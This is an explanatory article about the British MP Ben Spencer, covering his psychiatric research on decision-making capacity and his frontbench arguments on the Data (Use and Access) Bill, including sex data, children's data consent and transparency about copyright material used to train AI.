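# Ben Spencer on data, copyright and the regulation of AI

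## Who Ben Spencer is and what a shadow minister does

Ben Spencer is a British Conservative politician and former psychiatrist. He has been the Member of Parliament (MP) for Runnymede and Weybridge, a constituency in Surrey, since December 2019, and has spoken for his party on technology, including AI, since November 2024. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election and became the Official Opposition, the largest party not in government. Spencer has never been a minister. His work on AI consists of questioning ministers and telling Parliament what his party would do differently. He did much of this while Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill (the Data Bill), which became law in 2025.

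### Psychiatry and research

Spencer went to a state grammar school in the West Midlands and to medical school in London, according to *Dr Ben Spencer MP*, a biography from his local party, Runnymede and Weybridge Conservatives. He then worked for ten years as a National Health Service (NHS) doctor specialising in mental health, and became a consultant psychiatrist. During that time he took a master's in mental health law and a PhD on decision-making capacity. He also sat on a working group of Sir Simon Wessely's independent review of the Mental Health Act, the law that allows doctors in England and Wales to detain and treat people with mental disorders.

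Decision-making capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. An adult with capacity may refuse an operation even if the surgeon thinks the refusal is foolish. If the adult lacks capacity, other people decide according to the patient's best interests. Spencer studied best interests for his master's degree.

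His research dealt with schizophrenia and related psychoses. In *Diversity or disarray?*, Spencer, Shields and colleagues (2017) asked how many people with these illnesses can decide about treatment or about taking part in research, and what distinguishes those who cannot. They screened 11,658 references and kept 40 studies. Their pooled estimate was that 48% of hospital inpatients had the capacity to decide about treatment. Patients who did not recognise their own illness (a "lack of insight" in psychiatry) were much more likely to lack capacity over treatment, while problems with memory and other cognitive functions mattered most for decisions about research. Years of education made a detectable difference, but age, sex and ethnicity did not. The studies varied widely, and the reviewers rated most of them at critical risk of bias.

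In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable* (2018), Spencer, Gergel and colleagues next studied two different decisions in the same patients, 84 inpatients on eight wards in south London, three-quarters of whom were formally detained. Spencer interviewed them all and assessed whether each could decide about their own admission and treatment, and whether they could decide about joining a biobank, a research project that stores blood or saliva samples, links them to medical data and offers donors no treatment in return. About half (51%) had capacity to decide about the biobank, but only 31% had capacity to decide about treatment. Eighteen patients could make only the research decision, and three could make only the treatment decision. For two of those three, the obstacle was disordered thinking, which stopped them taking in new facts about the biobank but left them able to reason about a treatment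 they already knew.

Spencer and his co-authors concluded that a diagnosis, or even severe illness, does not settle whether someone can make a given choice, and that researchers should stop avoiding psychiatric wards. They acknowledged that their sample was biased, because the team could not approach some patients due to a risk of violence, and those who took part had to be willing to sit through more than 90 minutes of interviews.

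### Election and early posts

Dr Ben Spencer MP wrote on his website in 2021 that he entered politics partly because he realised that better law could help thousands more patients than a single doctor could treat. He was responding to a government consultation on reforming the Mental Health Act, and asked for patients to have more autonomy and the same respect for their rights as people with physical illnesses.

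He first stood for Parliament in 2017, in Camberwell and Peckham, and came second to Labour's Harriet Harman with 12.8% of the vote. In December 2019 he won Runnymede and Weybridge with 54.9% and a majority of 18,270. He held the seat in 2024, a very bad year for his party, with 38.2% and a majority of 7,627, according to UK Parliament's *Ben Spencer Elections won*.

From March 2020 to May 2024, Spencer sat on the Work and Pensions Committee, a group of MPs that examines the department in charge of benefits and pensions. These dates come from StreetGuide's *PARLIAMENTARY DETAILS*, a copy of Parliament's record, which also lists him on the joint committee of MPs and peers on the draft Mental Health Bill from July 2022. He held junior party posts in these years. In October 2022 he became parliamentary private secretary, an unpaid aide, to the party chairman Jake Berry, and from November 2023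 until the 2024 election he was a deputy chairman of the party, responsible for disability and diversity.

### His titles since 2024

Rishi Sunak stayed on as Conservative leader for some months after losing the election, and gave Spencer a post in the shadow health team covering mental health, prevention and public health. Spencer held this post from 19 July to 6 November 2024, according to *Ben Spencer*, his profile on TheyWorkForYou, a site that tracks MPs' work. On 6 November, under the new leader Kemi Badenoch, he became Shadow Minister (Science, Innovation and Technology). Alan Mak led that team as shadow secretary of state until Julia Lopez took over in July 2025.

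Spencer is currently Shadow Minister for AI. ConservativeHome, a news site about the party, gives him that title in its full list of frontbenchers, published on 2 September 2026, which places him in the shadow Cabinet Office team and Lopez in science, innovation and technology. UK Parliament's member page, *Dr Ben Spencer*, lists his role as "Shadow Minister (Cabinet Office)". The two titles are compatible because he covers AI within the Cabinet Office team. He is not a member of the shadow cabinet itself. The Conservative Party's announcement, *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026), does not include him and lists Alex Burghart in the senior Cabinet Office post.

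The AI title therefore dates from September 2026, not November 2024. Spencer made his speeches on the Data Bill and copyright as a shadow minister for science, innovation and technology, a role in which AI was one subject among several.

### What a shadow minister can and cannot do

The Leader of the Opposition appoints a team of shadow ministers to match the government's ministers. *Shadow cabinet*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the job as scrutinising the corresponding minister and developing policy for the party. The job can also prepare someone for government. Most of Keir Starmer's shadow cabinet kept their subjects when Labour took office in 2024. After the reshuffle of August 2026, 70 of the 118 Conservative MPs had a place on the front bench.

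Questioning ministers is the most visible part of the work. On 14 May 2025 the Speaker called Spencer to speak as "the shadow Minister", and Spencer asked Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, how he would measure his planned productivity gains, what would count as success, and by when. Kyle answered that the government was using technology to raise productivity across Whitehall. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record, includes the exchange in *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025).

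A shadow minister also replies for the party in debates. Some are held in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister speaks last and MPs cannot vote on the topic. Spencer replied for the Opposition there in April 2025, in a debate that Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025) reproduces, and again in December 2025, in a debate on AI safety.

When a bill is before the House, a shadow minister can propose changes to its text (amendments) or additions to it (new clauses), which MPs may then debate and vote on. Any MP can do this, but a frontbencher does it on behalf of a team. In the debates on the Data Bill, Spencer spoke of "our new clause 20" and of meetings that "the shadow DSIT team" had held with industry (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*). DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which his team shadowed.

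As a shadow minister, Spencer has no executive power. He cannot instruct civil servants, spend public money or make regulations, and he cannot win a Commons vote when the government has a majority and its MPs vote with it. The defeat of an Opposition amendment is therefore weak evidence that the argument for it was poor. Opposition proposals become law mostly when ministers concede the point or when the House of Lords, where no party has a majority, takes them up.

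By convention, frontbenchers speak and vote for an agreed party position, and are expected to resign if they cannot support it. Ministers therefore treat what a frontbencher says as the party's position. In March 2026, for example, Spencer questioned Ian Murray, a minister taking regulations under the Data Act through committee. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision)* (2026) records Murray replying that the government did not agree with "the Conservative party" about a new clause it had tabled.

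A frontbench speech is good evidence of Conservative policy. It is also some evidence of what Spencer himself thinks, since he took the post and presumably helps choose the arguments. But it cannot show how firmly he holds a view, or whether he would have put it differently if he were speaking only for himself.

Spencer no longer held the health brief when he spoke on the bill that became the Mental Health Act 2025. England and Wales have one law for severe mental disorder, based on a patient's status and risk, and another for capacity, based on autonomy and best interests. "I strongly believe that the two need to be merged," Spencer told MPs, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Ben Spencer contributions to the Mental Health Act 2025*. He wanted capacity and best interests to govern treatment without consent for mental disorders as well. The Labour MP Sojan Joseph suggested that a merger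 was unnecessary, since existing safeguards already cover people who lack capacity and are held outside locked settings. There is little reason to doubt that the view is Spencer's own, since he was arguing from his own research and said "I", whereas on AI he more often says "we".

### How a bill becomes law

A bill can start in either House of Parliament. The Data Bill started in the Lords, which is why its title carried the word "[Lords]" while it was in the Commons. In each House it goes through the same stages:

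- First reading, a formality at which the House hears only the title.
- Second reading, a debate on the principle of the bill.
- Committee stage, where members go through the text line by line. In the Commons a small committee usually does this, with a minister and a shadow minister facing each other.
- Report stage, where the whole House can consider further amendments and new clauses.
- Third reading, the last debate on the bill as it then stands.

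Both Houses must agree on identical wording. If the second House has changed the bill, it returns to the first, which can accept each change, reject it or offer something else. The bill then passes back and forth until the Houses agree, a stage known as ping-pong. The Lords usually give way because peers, unlike MPs, are unelected. If both Houses insist on their positions and neither offers an alternative, the bill is lost. Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, turns an agreed bill into an Act.

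Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year, but not bills that began in the Lords. The Data Bill began there, so the government needed the peers to agree, which gave them a stronger bargaining position than usual. Ping-pong on the bill ran through May and into June 2025. Spencer questioned Kyle during this period, on 14 May, and reminded the House that it would be voting on accurate public data later that day.

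Acts often leave details to regulations, which ministers draft afterwards. MPs can approve or reject these regulations but not amend them, so at the committee in March 2026 Spencer could press Murray but not change the text.

### The ministers opposite him

Kyle was Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, the head of DSIT, until Liz Kendall succeeded him in September 2025. Chris Bryant, a minister of state in the same department, handled the Data Bill in the Commons and was Spencer's direct opponent for most of it. Kanishka Narayan joined DSIT in September 2025 as a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest ministerial rank, with responsibilities that included the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models.

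In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. Labour stayed in power, so the Conservatives remained the Official Opposition. On 20 July Burnham made Narayan the first cabinet-level minister for AI, and the government announced that it would dissolve DSIT and divide its work among other departments, as the law firm Akin reported in *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). Narayan now works in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. His business portfolio includes AI policy and data infrastructure, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Digital identity and online harms went to the culture department, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector* by BCS, the professional body for computing.

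Badenoch reshuffled her own team on 31 August, and Spencer moved to the shadow Cabinet Office team within days. He is opposite Narayan again, but no longer on equal terms, because Narayan attends Cabinet and Spencer is not in the shadow cabinet. His brief is also narrower than before. Digital identity, which he spoke about at length during the Data Bill, now falls to the department that Rebecca Paul shadows.

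## Accurate data, proof of identity and children's consent in the Data Bill

The Data Bill covered far more than AI, and most of it caused little argument. The long title of UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) covers customer data, services that verify facts about people, records of pipes and cables under streets, the registration of births and deaths, and privacy.

The bill's opening clauses let ministers set up smart data schemes, in which businesses in a sector securely share a customer's data with the customer or with another company the customer has authorised. Banks already do this through open banking. According to Parallel Parliament, Kyle told MPs at second reading that smart data could make switching energy supplier as quick as switching bank accounts.

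The next part of the bill covered digital verification services, which are certified to let people prove facts about themselves, such as their age, electronically. The bill created a register of these services and a trust mark for them to display. It also allowed public authorities to share information about a person with a registered service at that person's request. A tenant or new employee could then prove who they are without having to find old paper documents.

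Much of the rest of the bill amended the UK GDPR, the main law on how organisations may use personal data. It replaced the Information Commissioner, a single office-holder who regulates data protection, with a board called the Information Commission. It also changed the rules on scientific research and on decisions made by computer, and required online services to consider how best to protect children when designing how they use data. Other clauses required suppliers of NHS computer systems to meet common standards, so that hospitals and GPs could read each other's records.

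The Conservatives had tried to pass two earlier versions, the first in July 2022. The second ran out of time when Rishi Sunak called the 2024 election. Sir John Whittingdale, who had taken that version through committee as a minister, called Labour's bill "almost identical", and Kyle agreed that a lot of it came from the earlier bill. Kyle said that Labour had offered to help pass the Conservative bill in the last days before the election, but that Sunak's government had refused.

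Spencer had little reason to oppose the Data Bill. Winding up for the Opposition at second reading on 12 February 2025, he introduced himself as "a self-professed data geek" and called his party the bill's "original architects", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Ben Spencer contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act*. He praised the smart data schemes and the verification services. As a former doctor, he focused on NHS records, where he expected faster sharing to improve clinical decisions. He complained about accuracy, saying that "biased data is worse than no data, and wrong data is worst of all".

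### Proving one fact at a time

At the bill's first committee sitting, on 4 March 2025, Spencer explained what he liked about verification services. A nightclub needs to know that a customer is old enough to come in. If the door staff scan a driving licence, the club also acquires the customer's name, address and date of birth, and may keep them. A verification service could confirm only that the customer is over 18, which Spencer called proportionate disclosure. He asked whether the code of practice for public authorities would cover it, and Bryant said yes.

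The Liberal Democrat Steff Aquarone wanted to require organisations to offer a non-digital way of proving identity wherever practicable, for people who cannot or will not use a digital one. Spencer sympathised, but was unsure about putting the same duty on small businesses as on public services. Bryant argued that equality law already protected some of these people, and later that the duty would be hard on businesses that exist only online, such as internet banks. The government did not accept the proposal.

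### The argument about sex data

The most heated dispute over verification services was about how they would record a person's sex. Spencer's argument had four steps:

1. A verification service relies on records that public authorities already hold, and nobody will routinely go back to the original papers.
2. Some of those records are unreliable about sex, because authorities have mixed it up with gender identity.
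3. Some uses of the data depend on biological sex, including cervical and prostate screening, medical research and access to single-sex services.
4. Verification services would therefore spread existing errors and make them harder to correct.

He said that if Parliament did nothing, it would bring in "self-ID by the back door". Self-ID means treating people as the sex they declare themselves to be, which has never been the general legal rule in the UK.

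Spencer cited a review by Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, as evidence of the errors. He told MPs on 7 May 2025 that she had found people missing from health screening, risks to the integrity of research, and inaccurate police records (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He complained that DSIT had had her report since the previous September but had made no formal statement on it. Bryant replied that the government had published the review and that departments were considering how to respond.

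Spencer also relied on the Supreme Court's April 2025 ruling that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, even for someone with a gender recognition certificate, which legally recognises a person's acquired gender. He told MPs that public bodies must therefore collect data on biological sex to meet their equality duties. This was an inference from the ruling, which had settled the meaning of "sex" in one Act. Bryant said that Spencer's proposal went "significantly further" than the ruling.

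The proposed new clause 21 would have required ministers to issue regulations within three months that bound every public authority collecting sex data. "Sex" would have meant sex at birth, though where the law allowed, an authority could also have recorded the acquired gender shown on a person's certificate. Each authority would have had 12 months to review its existing records and 18 months to correct or erase the wrong ones. Until ministers had approved an authority as a reliable source, verification services could have taken a person's sex only from the register of births.

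### Privacy, human rights and the votes

Privacy objections had begun before Spencer tabled the clause. The Lords had added a provision that would have required public authorities to tell a verification service whether an entry such as a person's sex had changed. Kyle said at second reading that this would pass on too much personal data, and that he could not declare it compatible with human rights law. The government removed the provision in committee, despite Spencer's opposition. Spencer argued that it respected privacy because businesses should ask for someone's sex only if they needed to know it, and would then need the true answer.

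That reply works for an ordinary request about a person's sex, but it does not address Kyle's point that authorities would have to report changes by default. A record of a change can reveal that someone is transgender, which is more than a recipient would learn under the nightclub principle.

New clause 21 concerned the records themselves and drew wider protests. Vikki Slade, a Liberal Democrat, said it would put birth sex on driving licences and passports, exposing trans people whenever they bought an age-restricted product, changed jobs or travelled. Siân Berry of the Greens called it a "mass outing" and objected that it would reverse changes people had already made to their records. Labour's James Naish could see why the NHS might need the information, but not why the driving licence agency would. Allison Gardner, also Labour, supported accurate data on both sex and gender identity, but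 was uneasy about how individuals would have to prove such facts and asked whether religion and sexuality would be next.

Bryant opposed the clause for the government, arguing that recording biological sex in every case, whether or not the circumstances justified it, could breach the right to private life. He said the clause also took no account of the control that the Gender Recognition Act 2004 gives certificate holders over who learns their history. He thought it unnecessary too, since people would mostly use verification services to prove their age, address, qualifications or right to work, for which sex is irrelevant. He pointed out that the Conservatives had put no such rule in their own version of the bill.

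Spencer answered that the clause was about "data accuracy, not ideology" and would not out anyone. He said trans people also need screening based on their biological sex. A week later he added that the UK GDPR already required accurate records, so the clause only set a timetable. He also said it did not settle what an identity document should show for the roughly 8,500 people with gender recognition certificates.

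Spencer was right that the clause did not require any authority to print birth sex on a licence, or to collect sex data without a lawful reason. But his critics were right that any authority that did record sex would have had to hold birth sex for everyone. Trans people's privacy would then have depended on who could see the record. Existing data protection law would have limited that access, but the clause added no new safeguard. Bryant's point about everyday use also weakens the case for urgency, because few errors will spread through verification services if few people use them to prove their sex. However, it does not address the problems Sullivan found in screening and police records, which exist with or without digital identity.

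MPs rejected new clause 21 by 363 votes to 97. All but six of the 97 were Conservatives, and the Liberal Democrats voted against the clause. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that on 12 May the Lords backed a narrower version from the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose by 164 to 152. It would have required ministers to check whether the authorities supplying verification services recorded sex reliably, and given them a power to define sex data in a common data dictionary. Two days later, Spencer urged MPs to accept the Lords' version. The government refused, and the changes did not reach the final Act.

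### A review first, then a higher age

Spencer's other main addition, new clause 19, dealt with the digital age of consent, which was 13 at the time of the Data Bill. This is the age from which a child can agree to an online service processing their data. Below that age, a parent has to agree. It matters only where a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data, and it is not a legal minimum age for using social media.

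Damian Hinds, a Conservative former education secretary, told MPs that the consent age of 13 originated in a 1998 American law. The European GDPR had set 16 as the default but let countries choose a lower age. Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands kept 16, and Britain chose 13.

New clause 19 would have required the technology secretary to review the rule for social media within 12 months of Royal Assent. The review would have had to consider whether raising the age to 16 was desirable, given the evidence on children's education and social and emotional development, and whether it was workable for particular platforms shown to be unsuitable for under-16s. Within six months of the review, the minister would have had to lay before Parliament a plan for raising the age, "unless the review concludes that such changes are unnecessary".

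Spencer told MPs that this meant moving to 16 within 18 months unless the evidence pointed the other way. The text was weaker, since it required only a plan for the rise within 18 months and left the review to a minister who could have found the change unnecessary. Because the bill became law in June 2025, the plan would have been due by December 2026.

Spencer doubted that a higher age could yet be enforced and wanted a review first, saying there was "no point in immediate restrictions if they cannot be implemented". Parliament would have to define social media without catching education and health apps or messaging services such as WhatsApp. It would also have to know whether age checks work on 13- to 15-year-olds and what identification children that age could use. The Online Safety Act 2023 was only just taking effect, and he thought it might make the change unnecessary.

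The Liberal Democrats thought the evidence of harm was already strong enough. Their new clause 1 would have immediately raised the age to 16 for social networks that use personal data to choose content or target advertising, with exceptions for education and health. Munira Wilson asked Spencer why he would not back it and settle the practical problems during implementation. He replied that its definition might catch WhatsApp. But the clause covered only data used to personalise content, and only services that help users share material with a wider audience, so the problem was probably smaller than he suggested.

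Max Wilkinson, another Liberal Democrat, pointed to newspaper reports that the Conservatives wanted to ban under-16s from social media, and said the party had plainly briefed the papers to say so. Yet the clause offered a review of data consent. "It cannot be both," he told Spencer, and he asked three times which it was. Bryant also said he was lost, and asked whether the Conservatives thought the age should rise.

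Spencer said the age at which children can consent to the use of their data should rise, unless direct evidence showed the rise to be unnecessary. In his closing speech he said the clause would create "a de facto position" in which children faced restrictions on unsuitable platforms. He did not say whether the party had briefed the press. His reply was consistent with the clause, which leaned towards a rise, but it did not answer Wilkinson's objection. A child whose parents consent can still use a platform, so a higher age of consent is not a ban. Earlier in the same debate Spencer had argued against "outright bans or blanket restrictions".

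Bryant, for the government, said that Parliament had struck the right balance when it chose the age of 13 in 2018. He added that new child safety rules would apply from July, and that scientists led by Amy Orben of Cambridge were studying how best to investigate the effects of phones and social media on children. MPs defeated new clause 19 by 294 votes to 160. The Liberal Democrats voted for it, after their own clause had lost by 295 to 76 with no Conservatives voting for it.

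Ten months later, the government was consulting the public on social media access for under-16s. Questioning Ian Murray in committee on 4 March 2026, Spencer said that if ministers had accepted new clause 19, their review would already be well under way. Murray replied that the question was not straightforward, that some charities strongly opposed a ban, and that young people needed a say. He said the Conservatives "already support the ban" and should say so in the consultation. The exchange appears in Hansard's *Draft Climate Change Levy (Fuel Use and Recycling Processes) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which covers that committee and another held the same day.

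Spencer did not dispute Murray's description of his party's policy. Instead, he asked whether campaigners could flood the consultation, since he had seen nothing in the online form that tied a response to a person. If Murray was right, the Conservatives had moved from supporting a review that would probably raise the age of consent to supporting the outright ban that Spencer had argued against in May 2025. The Data Act had left the age of consent at 13, although online services' duty to consider children's protection when designing how they use data took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Magrath.

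### Deepfakes and automated decisions

Spencer and the government agreed about sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people. The Conservative peer Baroness Owen had campaigned to make creating them a crime. The bill made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented, and a separate offence to ask someone else to create one. The government changed "soliciting" to "requesting" in the second offence because soliciting can imply payment. It also let courts take the images, and the devices holding them, from people convicted of requesting them.

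On 7 May Spencer congratulated Owen, thanked ministers for the constructive approach they were "now taking", and said the House was in unison. A week later, according to Westminster Brief, the government accepted Owen's further amendments, which required it to review how the "reasonable excuse" defence works in these offences and report to Parliament.

Spencer said less about automated decisions, the part of the bill that most directly affected everyday uses of AI. Under the old law, people had a general right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by computer, such as the refusal of a loan. The bill kept tight limits on decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, but allowed others if the organisation told people about them and let them object and ask for a human to step in. The Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey warned at second reading that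 the change could expose journalists' sources. *Data Use and Access Bill, House of Commons Committee Stage (2025)*, a briefing sent to the committee, argued that the bill was scrapping safeguards on automated decisions when more were needed.

Spencer spoke on these clauses at the third committee sitting on 11 March 2025, in a contribution of 97 words. *Speeches by Spencer*, Beyond the Vote's log of his contributions, records that he called the debate "particularly interesting" and said automated decisions were already everywhere, giving the Spotify app on his phone as an example. He did not take up the subject in his main speeches at second reading or report stage, and none of the Opposition's new clauses at report stage dealt with it. The Liberal Democrats proposed that a human reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the computer's decision. The new rules came into force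 on 5 February 2026.

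## Copyright and transparency in AI training

The Data Bill did not mention copyright when the government introduced it. Peers added the subject in January 2025, and by late May it was the last dispute stopping the bill from becoming law.

AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. They often gather it with crawlers, which copy material from websites automatically. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone copying a work in the UK needs permission unless an exception applies. An exception added in 2014 allows copying for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer), but only for non-commercial research.

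On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. It set out four options and preferred an opt-out, under which AI companies could train on any work unless the rights holder had objected. It also said the application of UK copyright law to training was "disputed". The consultation received more than 11,500 responses before it closed in February.

Many rights holders rejected both the plan and the description of the law. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, told the bill committee that AI developers were already stealing intellectual property on a mass scale. An opt-out would also leave individual writers and photographers to object for themselves. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, thought tech companies could build simple tools for opting out, but had no reason to if they could otherwise have the works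 for free. Ministers replied that they wanted rights holders to have more control and more licensing income, and would go ahead only if the package achieved both.

Before the consultation had closed, Beeban Kidron, a peer and digital rights campaigner, won a Lords vote on a package of copyright amendments by 145 to 126, as Alliance News reported in *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025). The government removed the amendments in the Commons committee.

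### Spencer's argument

Spencer at first declined to say whether the Conservatives favoured an opt-out or an opt-in, which would require companies to get permission first. When two Liberal Democrats asked him at second reading in February 2025, he said it would be wrong to announce a position while the consultation was open, according to Parallel Parliament. He also said that any British rule would have to work alongside those of other countries.

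Spencer had a set of principles by the Westminster Hall debate of 23 April, and he developed them into an argument over the next seven weeks. The argument begins with the claim that copyright already applies to AI training. Bryant agreed, telling MPs on 7 May that companies working in the UK could use copyright material only with a licence or under an exception. However, a minister's reading of the law does not bind the courts, and Bryant was describing activities in the UK, while many of the largest models come from companies that can train them elsewhere. Spencer had mentioned this difficulty in April and said that no other country had solved it.

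His second premise is that owners cannot enforce their rights over uses they cannot see. Copyright is usually enforced by the owner rather than the state. The owner has to sue and needs evidence of copying, which in this case the AI company holds. On 3 June Spencer said that without transparency, copyright law is "a toothless instrument".

The campaigners could say the law was certain and still want to change it, because a person can have a clear right and no way to find out that someone has breached it. This is the best-supported part of Spencer's case. Bryant thought the campaigners were contradicting themselves, but he largely conceded the point by agreeing that transparency was "key".

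Spencer also argued, without giving figures, that uncertainty deters investment in both the creative and AI industries. Even if he is right, this supports any quick decision, since a law allowing an opt-out would also have ended the uncertainty. The case for his own policy therefore still depends on the first two premises.

Spencer concluded that the government should formally restate the law and require "proportionate transparency" about how AI companies use creative work, meaning that the duties should not overwhelm small companies. He did not discuss the drawback that lighter duties on small developers let rights holders find out less about what those developers have copied.

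### Is it a zero-sum game?

Spencer repeatedly said that AI and copyright were not a "zero-sum game", in which one industry can gain only what the other loses. Creators would earn money from licences, and AI companies would get good data they could use without fear of being sued. Bryant gave an example on 7 May, saying that publishers such as the largely academic Taylor & Francis were trying to license all their material to AI companies, both for the income and because they wanted AI to give good answers.

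Some deals benefit both sides, but the two industries still disagree about price. A company that has trained on a book without paying would be worse off if it had to buy a licence, even if the economy as a whole benefited. Large companies can also afford licence fees more easily than start-ups can. Spencer's answer to this was to help smaller AI firms get access to data. He did not say what an unwilling company should pay, or who should decide.

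### What a novelist could find out

Suppose a novelist suspects that an AI company has trained a model on her book, but the company has not disclosed its training data. She can ask the company's chatbot about the plot, but an accurate answer proves little, because the model could have learned it from reviews. Whole pages reproduced by the chatbot would be much better evidence, though the company may have used the book even if the chatbot does not reproduce them. A lawsuit to obtain the training data would be expensive and might fail.

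Under the disclosure rules that the Lords proposed in May 2025, a novelist could learn that an AI company had used her novel and how it had obtained the text. She might find that the company had licensed it from her publisher, or that a crawler had copied it from a pirate website. She could then ask for payment, complain to her publisher or sue.

Even with disclosure of training data, a writer might need a court to decide whether the copying took place in the UK and whether an exception covered it. She also would not know how much her book had contributed to the model, which matters if she is negotiating a fee. Spencer and the campaigners put transparency first because most of these problems arise only after she knows her book was used.

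### New clause 20

Spencer tabled his party's own proposal, new clause 20, for the debate of 7 May 2025. Parallel Parliament gives its text, which would have put four duties on the technology secretary:

- By 16 September 2025, issue a statement on how the 1988 Act applies to crawlers and AI models that may infringe copyright. The Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, could have published it.
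- By the same date, give Parliament a plan for "proportionate and effective" transparency about the use of copyright material in AI.
- Also by that date, give Parliament a plan to make it easier for start-ups and smaller AI companies to enter the market, by improving their access to data.
- By 1 July 2026, publish a technical standard for a digital watermark that computers can read.

A watermark of this kind is information embedded in a file. It would have identified licensed content and given details of the licence, so that a crawler could check the terms before copying it. It could help the novelist with e-books she publishes in future, but she could not use it to find out who had already copied her work, and a scan of the paperback would not carry it.

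The clause was milder than Spencer's rhetoric suggested, since it required only a plan and would not have made any AI company disclose anything. It was also close to the government's new clauses 16 and 17, which provided for an economic impact assessment and a report on transparency, licensing, technical measures and access to data within 12 months. Spencer mocked these as "a plan to respond to their own consultation". His version had earlier deadlines and added the watermark standard and the restatement of the law.

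Spencer called the restatement the most important part and asked Bryant to confirm formally that copyright protects creative works used by AI. Bryant did so. When Spencer asked for this in writing, Bryant replied that he had already said it in his speech and in several earlier debates. Spencer asked why creators were still uncertain. In his closing speech, Spencer quoted the "disputed" sentence and argued that because the government had created the doubt in an official document, it owed creators "at least an equal level of clarity" (Parallel Parliament).

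Spencer had a fair point about the consultation, because a formal notice would have corrected one official statement with another. But the notice would have had little legal effect, because a company that disputed the account of the law Bryant gave in Parliament could have disputed the notice too. Only a court ruling or a new Act would have settled the matter.

The Conservatives forced votes on their clauses about sex data and children's consent that evening, but not on new clause 20. MPs also voted on a Liberal Democrat clause based on part of Kidron's original package. The clause would have required ministers to make regulations obliging AI companies with UK links to follow UK copyright law wherever they trained their models. MPs rejected it by 287 votes to 88, and only six Conservatives supported it.

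### From doubts to support

A week later, on 14 May, MPs considered Lords amendment 49B, Kidron's replacement for her original package. Spencer backed the amendment, which was stronger than his own measure. He told MPs he had sympathised with earlier versions but had concerns about "their workability and prescriptiveness".

The original package, which the Liberal Democrats had retabled on 7 May, makes these concerns easy to understand. It would have required companies to disclose the web addresses their crawlers had visited and information identifying individual works, with monthly updates, and to use separate crawlers for search engines and AI training. The Information Commissioner would have enforced the rules, but Bryant said the office had neither the skills nor the resources to do so. He also doubted that a list of millions of web addresses would help anyone.

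Amendment 49B left more of the detail to ministers, but was still demanding. According to the text published by UK Parliament, it required regulations covering any AI service with a significant number of UK users or aimed at the UK market. Companies would have had to:

- publish information about the text and data used at every stage, from initial training to material the model looks up when answering a question;
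- give copyright owners an effective way to identify all of their works that had been used;
- name their crawlers and similar bots, and state who was responsible for each one and what it was for.

Ministers could have relaxed the rules for small companies, but they would have had to provide for enforcement and put draft regulations before Parliament within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

Spencer said the Conservatives had worked with Kidron to reach a version of the amendment they could support. He called it imperfect but "more reasonable than doing nothing". Bryant objected that it would not take effect at once, although campaigners were demanding immediate action. Spencer found this objection astounding, since laws often allow time for preparation. He was right that a delayed duty would still bring transparency sooner than having no duty, but Bryant also argued that Parliament should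 legislate on the whole subject together, not on transparency alone.

The Commons rejected 49B, officially because it would cost public money. On 19 May peers voted by 289 to 118 for another version, 49D, according to UK Parliament. It required AI companies to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works had been used and how the companies had obtained them. It dropped the detailed rules on bots and made enforcement provisions optional. Draft regulations would have been due six months after the government's copyright report, giving ministers time to finish studying the consultation first.

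Spencer thought this flexibility answered the government's complaints. On 22 May he called 49D a balanced clause with a "long-stop date", a final deadline for ministers to act, and said ministers had "run out of excuses" (Parallel Parliament). He also praised Kyle for admitting mistakes. Kyle had told MPs he once believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together, but now accepted that it could not. MPs rejected the amendment by 195 votes to 124 (Beyond the Vote).

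Spencer had moved from asking for a plan to supporting a legal duty of disclosure, partly because the amendments became less prescriptive with each round. He probably had tactical reasons too. His own clause had not been adopted, and the Lords could put far more pressure on ministers than he could.

### "Groundhog Day" and "The Gruffalo"

On 2 June peers defeated the government again, by 242 votes to 116, and sent back a third version, Amendment 49F, which no longer required disclosure regulations. Instead, within three months of the copyright report, the technology secretary would have had to tell MPs, among other things, how much copyright infringement AI training involved. The government would then have had to produce a draft bill on a fixed timetable.

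Spencer compared the next day's debate to *Groundhog Day*, the film in which a weatherman relives the same day until he learns from his mistakes. He argued that the government would keep losing in the Lords until it treated the amendments as a chance to change course. He said it had the votes in the Commons but had "lost this argument". He added that smaller AI firms were suffering too, because they could not get started while the rules were unclear.

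In Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025), Bryant replied that the government had already agreed to do the first half of 49F and that the second half was constitutionally odd. He knew of no Act that had ordered ministers to produce a later bill and specified its contents, and he asked who would decide whether the bill's enforcement measures were good enough. He also thought a draft bill would cause delay, because Parliament would examine the draft and then start again with the real one.

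The Conservative MP Sir Julian Smith answered that ministers had offered no date. When another MP asked for a timetable, Bryant said only "as soon as possible". His warning about delay would have been more persuasive if he could have promised a full bill sooner. MPs rejected 49F by 317 votes to 185, with 96 Conservatives and 64 Liberal Democrats voting to keep it.

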